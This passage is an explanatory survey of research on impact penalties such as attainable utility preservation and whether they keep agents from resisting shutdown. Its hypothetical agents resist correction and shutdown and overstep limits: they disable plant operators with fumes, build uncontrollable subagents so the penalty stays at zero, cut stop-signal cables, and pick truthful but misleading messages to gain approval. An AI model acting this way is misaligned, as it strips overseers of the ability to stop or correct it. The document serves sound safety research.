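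The same problem arises with human overseers. Suppose the plant's operators decide at the end of each hour whether to interrupt the agent, which could disable them by venting the fumes at any minute before then. If the agent does nothing for one minute, it can still disable them in the next, so the one-step comparison counts that power whether the agent acts or waits. The penalty for disabling them is therefore small, and becomes large only in the last minute, when waiting would mean losing the opportunity.

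Rollouts need a world model that can predict several steps ahead, and they can misjudge actions that make sense only as part of a series. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. If the agent does nothing in the rollout after leaving the ground, it can't prepare to land, and the penalty reflects a fall that the agent would have avoided. They suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout instead.

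### The five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. *Conservative Agency* first appeared in February 2019, and the numbers below come from its second version, of July 2019. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and a run lasts up to 20 steps. It earns 1 for completing its task, which is to reach a goal square in every gridworld except Offset. Each gridworld also has a side effect that the reward doesn't mention:

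- Options: the agent pushes a crate into a corner, from which it can never retrieve it.
- Damage: the agent bumps into a person who is pacing back and forth, which removes the person from the grid.
- Correction: the agent disables an off-switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps.
- Offset: the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back.
- Interference: the agent blocks a pallet that is on its way to a person.

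If the side effect occurs, the experimenters record a penalty of −2 that the agent never observes. Completing the task scores 1 without the side effect and −1 with it. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score is 0, for leaving the switch alone.

The agents had no information about which side effects mattered. In each trial, the experimenters drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random by giving every possible state of the grid a number between 0 and 1. They set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. A "model-free" version of AUP learned by trial and error and used the one-step comparison. It explored at random for 4,000 runs, then spent 2,000 more mostly following the best policy it had found. The full version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld and used rollouts. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a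 time:

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
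| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Every agent with a penalty passed Damage. The random auxiliary rewards depend on the state of the whole grid, including where the person is. Once the person is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains them, so it loses whatever the auxiliary rewards offered there. It avoids harming the person for the same reason that it keeps the crate out of the corner. Turner and colleagues found that five random rewards were enough, which they take as evidence that abilities to pursue different goals are correlated.

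Correction was much harder, and both relative reachability and decrease-only AUP disabled the switch, since staying on doesn't reduce any ability. Model-free AUP also penalizes increases, but it disabled the switch too because of its one-step comparison. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and then it would not complete any task that involved reaching a goal. Reaching the goal ends the run and brings every attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent receives 1 − λ, which is negative.

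An agent can therefore learn to avoid injuring people without learning to accept shutdown. The person in Damage has no power over the agent, and the switch in Correction is an object on the floor. Operators control the switch in the plant, but none of the five gridworlds has a person in that role. Removing such a person raises the agent's attainable utilities by preventing shutdown and lowers them by putting some states out of reach. For each auxiliary reward, AUP adds the two effects before taking the absolute value, so they can partly cancel.

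Krakovna and colleagues ran their own test in the Correction gridworld. With the inaction baseline, the decrease-only versions of relative reachability and AUP disabled the switch, while the versions that penalize any difference did not. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' results. With the starting-state baseline, however, every version left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. The penalty weight may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, whereas Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and report that their agent would have passed with a weight above 1.

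The result also depends on how a gridworld represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that their finding doesn't hold in another off-switch gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the run continues.

### The plant example under AUP

In the plant, the operators interrupt the agent with probability 0.3. For now, we assume that they do this even if the agent is idle, and that the rollouts are long enough to include the interruption. We also assume that each auxiliary reward takes its maximum value if the agent keeps running and is zero if the operators stop it. On average, the agent can then attain 0.7 of the maximum if it does nothing or follows the harmless plan, and all of it if it disables the operators.

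The scaled penalty for either harmful plan is (1 − 0.7) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. A finished task is worth 100 here and 1 in the gridworlds, so λ = 0.67 there is equivalent to λ = 67 here.

| | Harmless plan | Harmful plan, version A | Harmful plan, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 70 | 101 | 95 |
| Share of maximum attainable | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Deduction with λ = 67 | 0 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
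| Value to the agent | 70 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

The agent leaves the operators alone in version B but still vents the fumes in version A. λ has to be above 72.3 to prevent the venting. Unlike utility indifference, AUP can cancel the direct gain as well as the gain from removal if λ is high enough.

The difficulty is choosing λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that a designer who lowers it in fixed steps might go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. In version A, the operators are safe when λ is 80, and the agent disables them when λ is 70.

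The penalty protects overseers less when they rarely intervene. If the operators interrupt with probability 0.05, disabling them raises the agent's attainable utility only from 0.95 to 1, and the deduction falls to 3.5. The harmful plan in version A is ahead by 6, so λ would have to be above 114 to cancel that lead. An agent with λ that high would refuse any task whose completion ended its run.

Extra damage can reduce the penalty on the harmful plan. Suppose the fumes also corrode machinery the agent needs for its auxiliary goals, so that it can attain only 0.8 of the maximum afterward. Doing nothing would leave it at 0.7, so the scaled penalty drops from 0.43 to 0.14. The deduction is then 9.6, and version A is worth 91.4 before counting any loss to the main task. AUP penalizes the net change, so harm that makes the agent less able offsets the ability it gained by removing its overseers.

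### Overseers who respond to misbehavior

The calculations so far assume that operators would sometimes shut down an idle agent, and Correction shuts down an idle agent automatically. But real overseers are more likely to intervene because of something the agent has done.

Suppose that the operators never interrupt an idle agent, but that once it starts work there is a 0.3 chance that they object to something and stop it. Doing nothing now leaves the agent with everything it could attain. Disabling the operators leaves it with the same, so the harmful plan incurs no penalty. The harmless plan does, because it carries a risk of shutdown that idleness doesn't:

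| | Harmless plan | Harmful plan, version A | Harmful plan, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 70 | 101 | 95 |
| Share attainable after doing nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share attainable after the plan | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Deduction with λ = 67 | 20.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to the agent | 49.9 | 101 | 95 |

AUP makes the problem worse. The harmful plan's lead grows from 31 to 51.1 in version A and from 25 to 45.1 in version B, because AUP penalizes the agent for the risk of provoking its operators, and the agent can avoid that penalty by disabling them first. A higher λ increases the lead further.

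Longer rollouts don't solve the one-step problem. However long the agent waits, it is still running at the end and can still reach the operators, so its attainable utilities still reflect the option of disabling them.

The agent might still spare the operators for the same reason it spared the person in Damage, if losing them would make enough of its auxiliary goals harder to achieve. For version A with λ at 67, the loss would have to exceed 76% of everything the agent could attain. Removing the only person from a tiny grid eliminates a large share of the grid's possible states, but most things a machine could do in an industrial plant don't depend on whether particular people are alive.

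### Whose abilities the penalty protects

Turner and colleagues justify the penalty on increases by the designers' need to make corrections, but the formula measures only the agent's attainable utilities, not what the designers can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. If the agent locked the operators in the canteen when they had no intention of interrupting it, they would lose all control over the plant, but the agent's abilities might not change.

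A more recent experiment, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), shows the consequences of an impact penalty for a person in danger. Its gridworlds are based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns a reward only for reaching a target quickly. It can smash vats, which is irreversible, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one. The researchers trained the agent with and without a penalty that, like AUP's, uses random rewards to estimate an action's effects.

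In one layout, the trapped person's vat stood on the shortest route to the target. The agent without a penalty freed the person in 98.7% of runs because it was taking that route. With the penalty, it left almost every vat intact and freed the person in 0.3% of runs. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation, which the agent estimated from its own experience of getting stuck in vats, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. The penalty discouraged irreversible changes, as designed, but it did not penalize inaction, so it gave the agent no reason to help.

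### Tests since 2020

The five gridworlds are tiny, and full AUP needed a perfect model of them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine how patterns of cells grow and die. The agent needed only one random auxiliary reward to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, with modest overhead. The study looked at damage to the surroundings and did not address resistance to shutdown.

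Evidence that AUP makes agents accept shutdown still comes largely from the Correction gridworld, where the off-switch runs on a timer. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the gridworld results and says that it offers no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. An agent may also be able to escape the penalty by building a subagent.

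Researchers have continued to use AUP as one part of larger designs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its weight during use to keep the rate of undesirable outcomes near a chosen target. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of AUP among five separate objectives, but uses a different one to preserve people's access to the off-switch.

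## How subagents and self-imposed limits defeat attainable utility penalties

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) reduces an agent's reward when an action changes what the agent could attain. In 2020, Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that the agent can often avoid this penalty by building a second robot. The agent's own abilities stay the same, while the second robot does what the agent would have been penalized too heavily for doing itself.

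### The blue button and the red button

Armstrong's agent operates in a gridworld and earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The one auxiliary reward pays 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. Being close to the red button represents a kind of power that the designers don't want the agent to have. The agent can assemble and program a second robot from parts lying next to it.

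The agent starts 8 steps from the red button. If the discount factor is 0.95, its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is 0.95 to the power 8, or 0.66. One step from the button, it would be 0.95. Suppose for now that the designers penalize only gains in this utility, measured against a world in which the agent never acts. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so a heavily penalized agent takes a detour of 28 steps, which makes the blue button worth 0.24. A subagent could take the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 steps, for a value of 0.63. The agent benefits from building one if that takes fewer than 19 steps and doesn't incur a penalty.

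The subagent's walk incurs no penalty, even when it brings the subagent within one step of the red button. The formula uses the original agent's attainable utility, meaning the utility that would result if that agent now did its best to get the red button pressed. The original agent is still 8 steps away and the subagent doesn't take its orders, so its attainable utility stays at 0.66. Giving the subagent the same goal, including the penalty, wouldn't help, because the penalty would still refer to the original agent's abilities.

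The trick works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, the agent's own attainable utility would rise to 0.95 and it would incur the penalty. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to build subagents that even it cannot control.

Designers might want to add the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty, but they would first have to define what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that the agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder down the corridor. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could attain if it decided to turn south, and a subagent with fixed programming can't decide to turn either.

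Sometimes a subagent is the only worthwhile option. In Armstrong's grid, a one-way door just before the blue button stops the agent from going back toward the red one. Without the door, the end of the detour is only 4 steps from the red button. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent's penalty for the last few squares is about 0.37, which is more than the 0.24 it would gain. Alone, the agent would give up, but with a subagent it can stand still and incur no penalty.

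### How the baseline changes the result

Under AUP's usual stepwise baseline, doing nothing is never penalized. Once the subagent is running, the agent can do nothing forever, whatever the subagent does, so the agent could be penalized only for building the subagent.

Armstrong also describes how the agent can build the subagent without incurring a penalty. The agent assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants, and attaches the legs last. Throughout, the agent's fastest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, and the subagent can't help or obstruct it during the two idle turns. The agent's attainable utility therefore never changes, and after those two turns the subagent can act without any restrictions.

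The full version of AUP uses rollouts in which the agent does nothing, and these do restrain the subagent. The agent is actually doing nothing by then, so the subagent can't behave well in the predicted future and badly in the actual one. Armstrong concludes that such rollouts work like the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. Rollouts based on some other policy would fail, because the agent could program the subagent to behave well only while the agent appeared to follow that policy.

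Under the inaction baseline, the subagent may approach the red button but must not press it. If the button lies in the corridor, where any robot has to step on it to get through, the subagent has to take the detour. Walking toward the button would raise the agent's attainable utility to 1, because the agent could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The penalty was supposed to keep the agent from becoming able to press the button, but now it only keeps the subagent from pressing it.

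Penalties on losing power are harder to evade. In another version of the grid, the red button is 15 steps away and the subagent can move only if the agent gives up its own legs to it. If the subagent ignores the button, the agent can no longer get it pressed and is penalized for the loss. If the subagent presses the button, the auxiliary reward is used up, and the agent is penalized from then on. The agent can give away its legs without penalty only if the subagent obeys it, because the agent then keeps its power to get the button pressed.

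AUP penalizes both gains and losses in attainable utility, so the agent and the subagent have to avoid both. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash while carrying a bank card, since he could always withdraw more. If the agent starts 8 steps from the red button and gives away its only legs, the subagent must be ready to press the button on command and take exactly 8 turns to do it.

Armstrong's results for the different kinds of penalty are:

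| What the penalty covers | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's own power | Fails | Mostly fails |
| Losses of the agent's own power | Fails | Holds |
| Changes defined without reference to the agent | Fails | Holds |

For AUP with the inaction baseline, he judged that an agent could probably build a subagent that would mostly neutralize the penalty. A large set of auxiliary rewards would impose many conditions at once, but an intelligent subagent could satisfy more of them than a simple one, and it would only have to reduce the penalty. Subagents weaken relative reachability less because that penalty is meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, and a subagent doesn't help the agent get around that.

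### Restricting one's own future

The subagent is one case of a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. If Armstrong's agent could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight down the short corridor without a subagent. Passing right by the red button wouldn't raise its attainable utility, because it could no longer turn toward the button. Armstrong has compared this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so he could listen to the sirens.

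In Armstrong's most extreme example, the agent sits in a box inside its subagent. The subagent has promised to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, which keeps the agent's attainable utility at whatever level avoids the penalty. The agent never gives an order, and the subagent is in practice the same agent with fewer restrictions.

In the plant, the agent could use a subagent to remove the operators without incurring an AUP penalty. When the agent vented the fumes itself, AUP penalized it for raising the share of the maximum auxiliary reward it could attain from 0.7 to 1. Suppose the agent instead gives up 5 units of reward to build a subagent that vents the fumes and finishes the task. It programs the subagent to switch the agent off with probability 0.3 if the agent ever starts pursuing an auxiliary reward. This replaces the risk of shutdown by the operators, so the agent's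 attainable share stays at 0.7 and the penalty is zero.

| Value to the agent, with λ = 67 | Harmless plan | Agent vents the fumes | Subagent vents the fumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 70 | 72.3 | 96 |
| Version B | 70 | 66.3 | 90 |

A high enough λ stops the agent from venting the fumes itself, but no value of λ protects the operators from the subagent, because the penalty that λ multiplies is zero. The switch-off rule also leaves the agent no worse off, because the agent never intends to pursue an auxiliary reward.

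At least with rollouts, where penalties on losses still apply, the agent would still be penalized if enough of its auxiliary goals required the operators to be alive and well. But few of a plant's possible uses depend on particular people. AUP gives the agent a reason to build subagents that obey nobody, whereas under utility indifference it only lacked a reason to make its subagents obey a stop button.

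### Dropping the baseline

The trick works by keeping what the agent can attain after acting equal to what it can attain after doing nothing. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, so that the agent would be penalized for whatever it could attain. A subagent that made an auxiliary goal easy to achieve would then add to the penalty even if it was already running.

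A capable human would have the same effect. If the plant's engineers became very good at something that an auxiliary reward measures, the agent could collect that reward by letting them do the work. Its attainable utility would rise, and it would have a reason to stop them from getting that good. The commenter concluded that the penalty has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents, and suspected that a robust measure would need to include specific facts about the agent's surroundings.

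Turner replied that, if the agent can observe the whole state of the world, the change would stop people from actually pursuing the auxiliary goal. He thought the change might be a decent idea if the agent sees only part of the world. He disagreed that impact measures need more detail, since simple ones had already worked in complex environments. But whichever description of the incentive is right, the incentive is a bad one to give an agent that might benefit from incapacitating people.

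### Turner's reply

Turner's main response was to redesign the penalty. He accepted that a clever agent could exploit auxiliary rewards, and gave an example much like the plant's subagent. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for staying switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches it and, if the agent starts to maximize its survival, cuts its chances of surviving back to their original level. The agent could then gain any amount of power without changing its measured ability to survive.

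He proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own main reward, R. An agent seeks power in order to get more R, he argued, so that is the ability to penalize. It can't become better at getting R while its measured ability to get R stays the same, because the two are one quantity. Let V(s) be the most R the agent could collect from state s onward, and Q(s, no-op) the most it could collect if it idled for one step first. The redesigned reward is:

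R(s, a) − λ × max(V(after a) − V(after no-op), 0) ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

This formula includes three other changes. The penalty leaves out reward the agent collects immediately, so that the agent isn't penalized for doing its job. It covers only gains, because a cautious agent will often pass up opportunities and shouldn't be penalized for that. The divisor is now the amount the agent would lose by idling for one step. The one-step comparison barely penalized an agent for disabling its off-switch early, and dividing by this small loss is meant to fix that by making the penalty large again.

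Turner also considered whether the agent could raise the value of its penalized reward while keeping V, the value of plain R, low. He ruled this out because the penalized reward is R minus something that is never negative, so its value can never exceed V. Designers know what R is, so they don't need to know anything about human values.

In the Correction gridworld, the new version disabled the off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, while model-free AUP did so at any λ up to 1. The new version also wasn't penalized for reaching the goal.

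### What the reply leaves open

The inequality is correct, but it only sets an upper limit, and the formula doesn't keep that limit low. The formula penalizes the difference in V between acting and idling, so the penalty is zero if V is enormous but equal in both cases.

Armstrong used this to get around the new version too, building on a problem first raised by a commenter, Ofer. Suppose the subagent takes N turns to build. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent still for one turn and then maximize R if it is finished in N turns, but to start maximizing R immediately if it is finished in N+1. Pausing construction for a turn then doesn't change how much R the agent can expect, so continuing to build incurs no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and is never penalized again.

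Turner doubted that an agent would want a subagent that canceled every change in V, because he thought this would also destroy the agent's ability to get more R. One commenter answered that the actions being compared are the agent's own, so the subagent only has to cripple the agent until all the agent's actions lead to the same result. The subagent can then pursue R freely.

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that an agent undermines the penalty when it restricts its own future actions, but they disagreed about how discouraging this was. Turner noted that people had repeatedly declared AUP doomed by problems that turned out to be fixable, so he would be surprised if this one were fatal. Armstrong replied that people had also repeatedly proposed impact measures that he had then broken. Turner later said the problem was somewhat more likely than not to have no clean solution.

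Other critics objected to the choice of R itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought random auxiliary rewards were a good proxy for power, though a clever agent could exploit them. Without them, he said, the agent is told to optimize R but not to optimize it in the long term, which is a strange instruction and a poor measure of power. Turner gave the example of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity. Shah answered that this makes sense only because people know roughly what production capacity is. He wasn't sure whether increasing it would include repairing machines, making employees work longer hours or using propaganda to get other people to hand over their paperclips.

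Krakovna expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximize R, depending on λ. The agent in the plant example can behave this way. Suppose version B begins with three hours of preparation, followed by an hour in which the operators decide whether to interrupt. During preparation, an hour of work puts the agent ahead of where idling would leave it. The formula divides that lead by what the agent would lose by idling, which is the same amount, so each hour of work incurs a penalty of λ. In the fourth hour, the agent can wait for the decision without penalty, or vent the fumes, which raises its prospects from 70 to 95 and incurs another penalty of λ.

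Harmless plan: 70 − 3λ

Harmful plan: 95 − 4λ

The harmless plan is better than the harmful one only if λ is above 25, but at those values the harmless plan is worth less than 0, so the agent prefers to do nothing. If λ is below 23.75, the agent vents the fumes. With two hours of preparation, any λ between 25 and 35 would work, but a designer can't count on a task being so short. Turner showed that lowering λ slowly from a high value is safe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is much larger than the penalty for reasonable ones, for example ten times as large, but here the ratio is only 4 to 3.

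Even if the formula did prevent agents from gaining power, it wouldn't cover harm that gives them no power. Krakovna imagined an AI in a biology laboratory that earns its reward by designing new viruses. The penalty would discourage it from reading textbooks, because that would make it better at its job, but not from letting a virus escape and start a pandemic. Another commenter described a health assistant whose objective is best satisfied when its patient is dead and can no longer fall ill. Turner answered that he was trying to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and agreed that the agent might still do bad things. Killing one person who is in the way is a harm on this smaller scale, and the formula penalizes it only if it improves the agent's prospects compared with waiting.

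### The wider dispute about impact measures

Many researchers doubted the whole approach before Armstrong published his argument. In 2019, Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research but predicted that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner responded with a post, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, that asked other researchers for their reasons.

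Daniel Filan argued that any computer doing important work gives off heat, which changes the weather, and alters people's schedules, so they meet different partners and have different children. To treat these effects as small, an impact measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Filan suspected that designers with such a description could teach the AI human values directly and skip the penalty.

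Krakovna likewise expected random auxiliary rewards to depend mostly on things like the positions of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would ignore them, but it might also fail to perceive poisonous gas in a room, which the plant's operators would need it to notice. She saw a related problem with unpredictable effects, because penalizing them would rule out every action, while ignoring them might encourage the agent to cause harm through chains of events too complicated to predict. She still thought an impact measure that relied on some human values could be useful, as long as it was easier to design than a complete account of those values.

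In the discussion that followed, Turner objected that AUP measures what an agent can achieve and doesn't compare states of the world. Krakovna agreed that her point about air molecules doesn't apply if the only auxiliary reward is for survival. Turner later found that an agent could exploit this reward by building a machine to watch the agent.

Shah doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI able to do useful work. Wei Dai thought AUP aimed only to prevent catastrophic side effects. If so, an AI that was safe only because of AUP would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, where smaller harms also matter.

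Paul Christiano, whom Turner quotes in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, thought impact measures address an unlikely danger. He expected AI to make the world change ever faster until people no longer understood it well enough to steer it. An AI that helps people cope with such changes must have large effects, and it is unclear what "low impact" would mean for it. A low-impact AI would suit people who had agreed not to transform the world and were mainly worried about doing so by accident.

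*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests that some critics fault these measures for failing to do things they were never meant to do. That may be a fair answer to Christiano, because a penalty that stops an agent from gassing its operators can be worth having even if it does nothing to keep society on course. But it doesn't answer Filan or Krakovna, because if heat and air currents dominate the penalty, the operators' fate will barely affect it.

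## Penalties on reducing humans' ability to intervene

Designers could penalize an agent specifically for making its operators less able to stop it, rather than for its impact in general. Soares and colleagues considered penalties for deceiving or manipulating the programmers, blocking access to the shutdown button, and building new agents that have no button, but found this approach unsatisfactory.

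Soares and colleagues object that these penalties leave the agent's incentive in place. Suppose an agent with utility function U believes that its programmers meant to give it a different one and may try to replace U. The agent gains if they think U is what they intended. A penalty for deception doesn't remove that gain, and only gives the agent a reason to look for some exotic way of influencing their beliefs that the penalty doesn't count as deception. Soares and colleagues consider the search itself dangerous, even if everyone expects it to fail, because the programmers have then built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. They compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

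In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London a story that illustrates the objection. As DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) recounts, the drone in his story earned points for destroying missile sites but needed an operator's approval to strike. The operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, so it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's refusals.

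The Society included the story in its report on the summit, and it spread as if it described a real simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators in a simulation* quotes a correction that the Society added on 2 June, in which Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and calls the simulation a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He adds that the Air Force has never run the experiment and has no need to.

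The story is therefore no evidence of what a trained drone would do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that systems trained by reward often do surprising things, usually because they take directions literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring, and rarely because they have understood their situation and turned on their controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last piece fell so that it would never lose. Pausing a game is much simpler than attacking a tower, but in both cases the designers had failed to rule out an action that scored well.

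The plant's agent could do the same. Suppose it can also cut the cable that carries the stop signal, at a loss of 2 units of utility, or set off a fire alarm that empties the control room, at a loss of 3.

| | No penalty | 40 for injuring operators | 40 for injuring operators or cutting the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless plan | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Vent the fumes, version A | 101 | 61 | 61 |
| Vent the fumes, version B | 95 | 55 | 55 |
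| Cut the cable | 98 | 98 | 58 |
| Set off the alarm | 97 | 97 | 97 |

The penalty on cutting the cable must exceed 28, compared with 31 for venting the fumes in version A and 25 in version B. A penalty on injuries protects the people but doesn't stop the agent from cutting the cable. Since every way of preventing an interruption gains the agent 30, designers have to think of them all.

The objection is weaker when designers combine penalties with utility indifference. In this example, an agent with a compensation term values the harmless plan at 100, so it would lose by cutting the cable or setting off the alarm. Designers would then need a penalty only for the saving of 1 in version A.

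### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

In a 2025 design, revised for a workshop in 2026, Nayebi keeps the penalties and tries to ensure that no task reward can outweigh them. The agent has five separate utilities, ranked so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are satisfied.

Nayebi motivates the ranking with an impossibility result about environments that contain an action that shuts the agent down for a reward of 0, an action that rewires its reward to more than twice the normal maximum, and catastrophic states that the reward mistakenly scores above 0. No single reward function that the agent adds up over time can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such environment.

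The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which neither the agent nor the human sees the whole state of the world. As in the original game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to reply "on" or "off". Here acting at once disables the switch, and the agent may send messages with its proposal. Its utilities, from the highest rank to the lowest, are:

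1. Deference (U1): +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch-access preservation (U2): 0 if the agent doesn't change how likely the switch is to work, and as low as −1 if it does.
3. Truthfulness (U3): +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact (U4): between 0 and −1, from a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) adapted to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world.
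5. Task reward (U5): anything between −B and B.

For the second utility, let w be 1 in any state where an "off" reply would shut the agent down and 0 in any other state. Write E′ for an average over the states that the agent thinks possible after its move, and E0 for the same average if it had done nothing. Then:

U2 = −|E0(w) − E′(w)|

The fourth utility makes the same comparison for k auxiliary functions, u1 to uk, each of which gives a state a value between 0 and 1:

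U4 = −(1 ÷ k) × sum over i of |E0(ui) − E′(ui)|

These functions score the states directly, whereas the original AUP penalty measures how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could collect if it pursued that reward. In the 2025 version, "doing nothing" meant that nothing in the world changed, so the agent could incur a penalty for changes that people made during its turn. In the 2026 version by Nayebi, the rest of the world can still change while the agent does nothing.

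The agent maximizes a weighted sum, α1 × U1 + α2 × U2 + α3 × U3 + α4 × U4 + α5 × U5, with weights that decrease from α1 to α5. The ranking holds if the weights are far enough apart:

α1 > α3 + α4 ÷ 2 + B × α5

α3 > α4 ÷ 2 + B × α5

α4 > (2B ÷ c) × α5

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. In the plant, B is 101, the value of the harmful plan in version A. If c is 0.1, weights of 10,000, 7,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The sum is still a single number, and according to Nayebi, it avoids the impossibility result because of the gaps between the weights.

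Theorem 1 covers a single round of the game. If the weights satisfy the conditions, every optimal agent waits for a reply, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and keeps its impact penalty at zero. Within those limits it maximizes the task reward.

The proof replaces each forbidden move with a permitted one and shows that the total rises. At worst, an agent that waits also lies, has the largest possible impact and gets the worst task result:

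worst total when waiting = α1 − α3 − α4 − B × α5

At best, an agent that acts at once tells the truth, has no impact and gets the best task result:

best total when acting at once = −α1 + α3 + B × α5

With the plant's weights, these come to 899 and −4,899, so waiting is always better. The proof depends only on the agent's own utilities, so the agent waits even for a human who often gives the wrong reply.

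If the agent vents the fumes without asking, it gains at most 31 and loses 20,000 in deference. For that one choice, an α1 above 15.5 in version A or above 12.5 in version B would be enough. The proof requires much larger weights because it has to cover every combination of lies, impacts and task rewards.

Designers would have to estimate these utilities. Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on the chance that an imperfect agent fails in a single round. With the plant's weights, that chance is below 1% if the total error is below about 1.85. The total error is the agent's shortfall in planning plus four times the largest mistake in its estimated score. Scores can be as large as 26,101, so the estimates have to be extremely accurate. Nayebi called the design "implementable" in 2025 but wrote in the 2026 version that it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

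### A working switch that nobody can press

The value of w is 1 if the agent would shut down if it waited and the reply were "off", even when no human could give that reply. If fumes have left every operator unconscious, w is 1 whether or not the agent vents the fumes, so U2 is 0 and doesn't protect the operators. U2 does protect the switch, because cutting the cable changes w from 1 to 0 and lowers the agent's utility by 7,000 with the plant's weights. Any penalty above 28 would be enough.

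An auxiliary function that Nayebi added in 2026 comes closer to protecting people:

u1 = highest probability that anything else could switch the agent off within k steps while the agent does nothing

(Here k is a number of steps, which Nayebi sets to 1.) If only the operators can press the button, disabling all of them lowers this function from 1 to 0. If there are ten auxiliary functions and the other nine don't change, the impact is 0.1 and the agent loses 400. α4 must exceed 310 in version A and 250 in version B to prevent the venting.

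This protection disappears if something else could press the button. The function takes the highest probability over everything the environment might do, so a visitor standing by the button would keep the function at 1 even if the visitor didn't know what the button was for. The agent could then disable the trained operators without lowering the function's value.

The highest-ranked utility helps more. An agent that has to wait for approval must propose venting the fumes to the operators before doing it, and they will refuse if they understand the proposal. But they may not understand it. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out crucial information and relies on the impact penalty to block any irreversible result.

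The agent also has some reason to be selective about which true message it sends. When several have equally little impact, it chooses the one with the highest expected task reward, given how the human will respond. If one true description of a procedure gets approval 70% of the time and another 90%, the agent's expected rewards are 70 and 90, respectively.

If the approved procedure happens to fill the control room with fumes, only the impact penalty counts against it. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that waiting never disables the switch, which is why none of the three conditions mentions α2. It doesn't cover an approved action that disables the switch or the people who use it.

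The model also cannot represent silence, because the human always replies "on" or "off". A real system would need a rule for when no reply comes. If silence counts as "on", an agent that has disabled its operators can keep making proposals, receive the full score for deference and finish the task, earning 101. If silence counts as "off", the same agent gets nothing done and loses the 70 it could have expected from the harmless plan.

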